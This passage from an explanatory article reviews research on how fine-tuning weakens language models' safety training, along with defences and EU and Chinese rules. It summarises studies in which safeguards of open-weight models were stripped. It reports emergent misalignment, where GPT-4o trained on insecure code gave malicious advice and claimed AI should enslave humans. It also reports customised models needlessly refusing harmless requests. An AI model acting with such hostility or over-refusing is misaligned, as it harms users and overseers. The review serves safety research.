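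Researchers still disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, that it depends on a small share of the parameters, and that models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, which used far more data. These could all be partly true.

Customisation doesn't always do this much damage. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to sort news articles by topic, and its compliance with harmful requests in the HarmBench test rose only from 7% to 8%. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained five models on school maths problems, which raised their compliance with harmful requests from 9% or less to between 11% and 29%. Goel and colleagues went through their data 20 times, while Wang and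 colleagues went through theirs three times at a lower learning rate, so the number of passes and the learning rate may matter as much as the subject.

### What people actually publish

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested customised models published on Hugging Face. The table shows how many points higher or lower, out of 100, the small models scored on average than the assistants they were based on. Higher is better in every row.

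| | Eight Llama models, 1 billion parameters | Four Qwen models, 1.7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handling harmful requests safely | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Answering harmless requests that look suspicious | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

The Qwen models had become much more likely to refuse harmless requests, the opposite of what Qi and colleagues had feared. Even the Llama figure overstates the effect of customisation, because one of the eight models is the original base model. Without it, the average loss of safety is 3.1 points, and some of the remaining models had been made unsafe on purpose.

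These differences are uncertain. Three language models judged the replies, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Using a single judge could turn a measured gain in safety into a loss. Han and Takahashi also chose well-documented models, whose developers may have been more careful than most.

### Limiting the damage during training

Goel and colleagues penalise the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. For each batch of examples, the loss is

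(1 − β) × task loss + β × drift,

where the task loss is the ordinary loss on the new replies and drift is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. A safety critic gives each batch a risk score, s, between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1 + 0.8s. For a batch of printer questions with a risk score of 0, 90% of the weight goes to learning the new replies. For a batch of shoplifting tips with a score of 1, 90% goes to staying close to the original model. The critic is either a language model that judges replies or a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before it writes anything.

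Wang and colleagues protect only the tokens that matter most for refusals during customisation. They compared the base and assistant versions of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful questions and picked as safety tokens the 50 whose probability the assistant version raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". When they made these tokens more likely in the base model, its harmful compliance fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Making random tokens more likely had no such effect. Their method keeps the safety tokens' probabilities close to the original assistant's and leaves the rest mostly free to change.

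The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests after customisation. Goel and colleagues tested five models on HEx-PHI, while Wang and colleagues' figures are for Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench.

| Defence | Training data | Compliance without defence | Compliance with defence | Effect of defence on ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift penalty | Only harmful examples | 96–97% | 2–9% | – |
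| Drift penalty | Alpaca's examples, with 1–9% harmful ones | 63–95% | 1–9% | At most 6 points worse on general instructions, sometimes better |
| Drift penalty | Maths problems | 11–29% | 1–19% | About 3 to 4 points better at maths |
| Protected tokens | Maths, film reviews or news, with 10% harmful examples | 95% | 14–30% | 1 to 3 points less accurate |
| Protected tokens | Only news | 8% | 6% | 2 points less accurate |

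The drift penalty worked less well on some harmless data than on harmful data. The model Phi-3.5-mini complied with 2% of harmful requests after training on harmful examples, but with 19% after training on maths. This is probably because maths problems get low risk scores, which makes the penalty weakest on the kind of data an honest developer uses. The penalty also increases memory use, by anything from 5% to about double, depending on the version.

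When the data was harmless, there was little for token protection to fix, and it still reduced accuracy somewhat. The choice of tokens was not the main reason the method worked. With 10% harmful examples in the news data, compliance was 73% when the penalty covered the whole vocabulary and 69% when it covered only the safety tokens. Giving more weight to the most important tokens reduced compliance to 51.5%.

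The largest improvement came from correcting a flaw in the comparison with the original assistant. A harmful training example already contains the start of a compliant reply, and an assistant given that start is less likely to refuse. Wang and colleagues therefore also used the original assistant's predictions made without the user's request, which lowered compliance to 10.5%. They did not measure needless refusals, which could become more common when training favours words such as "cannot".

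### Repairing a model afterwards

An operator who downloads somebody else's customised model can't change how that person trained it, so Han and Takahashi developed a patch for models that are already trained. They compare how the original assistant internally represents harmful and harmless prompts, and use the difference to create the patch, a small change to the weights that strengthens safe behaviour. Operators can add it to any model based on the same original, without further training, and remove it later.

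For the eight small Llama models, the patch raised the average safety score by 8.5 points to 59.3, which is higher than the original assistant's 55.8 but still leaves many unsafe replies. The score for answering harmless requests fell by 2.1 points, and three of the eight models got worse overall. On models based on the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless requests fell by 7.6 points and the score for knowledge and reasoning fell by 2.5.

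An older method, RESTA, improved the small Llama models' safety by 5.9 points and made them slightly better at answering harmless requests. An operator worried about over-refusal might prefer it. Han and Takahashi tested their patch with fixed prompts, not against people who adapt their requests to get around it.

### When the new data is itself toxic

The printer company's support conversations may include replies from staff who lost their temper, and an assistant trained on them can learn to reply the same way. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem and cites earlier work in which toxic conversations making up 1% of the training data were enough to make a chatbot toxic. An attacker can plant such conversations, or a developer may collect them by accident from a forum like Reddit.

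Optimus first uses a safety-trained language model to classify whether each conversation is safe to continue. If the model classifies a conversation as unsafe, Optimus replaces the toxic reply with a polite one, so the training data still includes an example of how to answer an angry customer. After instruction tuning the assistant on the corrected data, Optimus uses DPO to make the polite replies more likely relative to the toxic ones they replaced.

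Cheruvu and colleagues report that Optimus worked even when the classifier's recall for one kind of toxicity had fallen by up to 85%, which matters because toxicity classifiers often miss abuse. But Optimus only deals with what the model learns from the new data. It does not aim to preserve the original model's refusals, so a company might also need one of the other defences.

All these defences are for people who want to keep the safeguards. People who want to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model generally can. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) weakened the safeguards of all 21 models they tested while largely preserving the models' abilities. They also point out that a model's original developer can't make others use a defence during or after customisation.

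### Narrow training and hostile replies

Customisation can also make a model hostile when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. After this training, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or produced claims that AI should enslave humans when asked open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The effect was weaker in an open-weight Qwen model.

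The apparent intention behind the code mattered, because the model did not become hostile when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model that did become hostile still refused many harmful requests, so a test that only counts refusals could miss the problem.

OpenAI's researchers offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining data. Strengthening it made a normal model give hostile replies, and weakening it made a hostile model behave better. On this account, training on bad code makes the model more likely to write like a bad character, whatever the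 subject.

The researchers also found that a few hundred good examples could reverse the change. They suggested watching such features for early signs of trouble. Anyone with the weights can look for these features, but few small operators have the expertise. It is much easier to ask a customised model some unrelated questions and read the replies.

### Whether to remove toxic text earlier

If hostile characters come from the pretraining data, filtering that data might remove them. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of web text. Removing toxic documents made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising toxicity. Removing the least toxic documents instead made them better at recognising it. Meta cited a similar benefit to explain why it left toxic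 text in Llama 2's training data.

Li, Chen and colleagues went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by adding toxic text on purpose. They trained versions of the one-billion-parameter open model OLMo on clean web text mixed with 0% to 25% 4chan posts. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic. It also made toxicity easier to separate from other concepts in the models' internal states, so steering a model away from toxic text did less damage to its other abilities. After steering, a model trained on about 10% 4chan text was less toxic than one trained only on clean text, but larger shares of 4chan text brought no further improvement.

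The two studies agree that toxic pretraining data makes a base model more toxic, but Li and colleagues were mainly interested in the model after detoxification. Adding toxic text therefore makes most sense for a developer who also detoxifies the model. People who download an open base model have to detoxify it themselves, and if they don't, they get a more toxic model and none of the benefit.

Both studies used models far smaller than most assistants in use in 2026. Li and colleagues also took their toxic text from a single forum, 4chan, whose slang may make it easier to separate from ordinary writing than abuse in general. Neither result justifies making 4chan text 10% of a large model's training data without first testing this at that scale.

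### Legal responsibility in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, anyone who substantially modifies such a model, and anyone who offers a chat service. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties directly limits how toxic the model's output may be.

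Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely and if the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires very large companies to ask for permission. Many open-weight models are therefore not exempt.

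The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

Someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training computation. Few people who customise a model use nearly that much, and Alpaca's instruction tuning, for example, used far less. Because the threshold is based on computation rather than the change in behaviour, a developer could remove most of an assistant's refusals without taking on a model provider's duties.

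Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer a chat assistant, including an open-source one, to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. The Act also bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. An assistant that calls a customer a useless idiot would probably not break either rule, provided the customer knows it is a machine.

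The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since the same date. It can demand documents, test models, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As with Mistral 7B, withdrawing an open-weight model would not affect the copies people already have.

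### China's rules on what a chatbot writes

China's interim measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, prohibit output that promotes ethnic hatred, discrimination, violence or obscenity. They make the company that offers the service responsible for what the model writes, as if the company had produced it. A company that discovers illegal output must stop the model from generating it, remove it, correct the model, for example by training it further, and report the matter to the authorities.

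A Chinese company that customises an open model and offers it to the public therefore can't blame the original developer for racist replies. This gives it a much stronger legal reason to retest the customised model than the AI Act does. But the measures also ban content that undermines state power or national unity, so a company that follows them has to suppress political criticism along with abuse.

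The Chinese measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and the AI Act exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes. Someone who customises an assistant at home for their own use has few duties under either.
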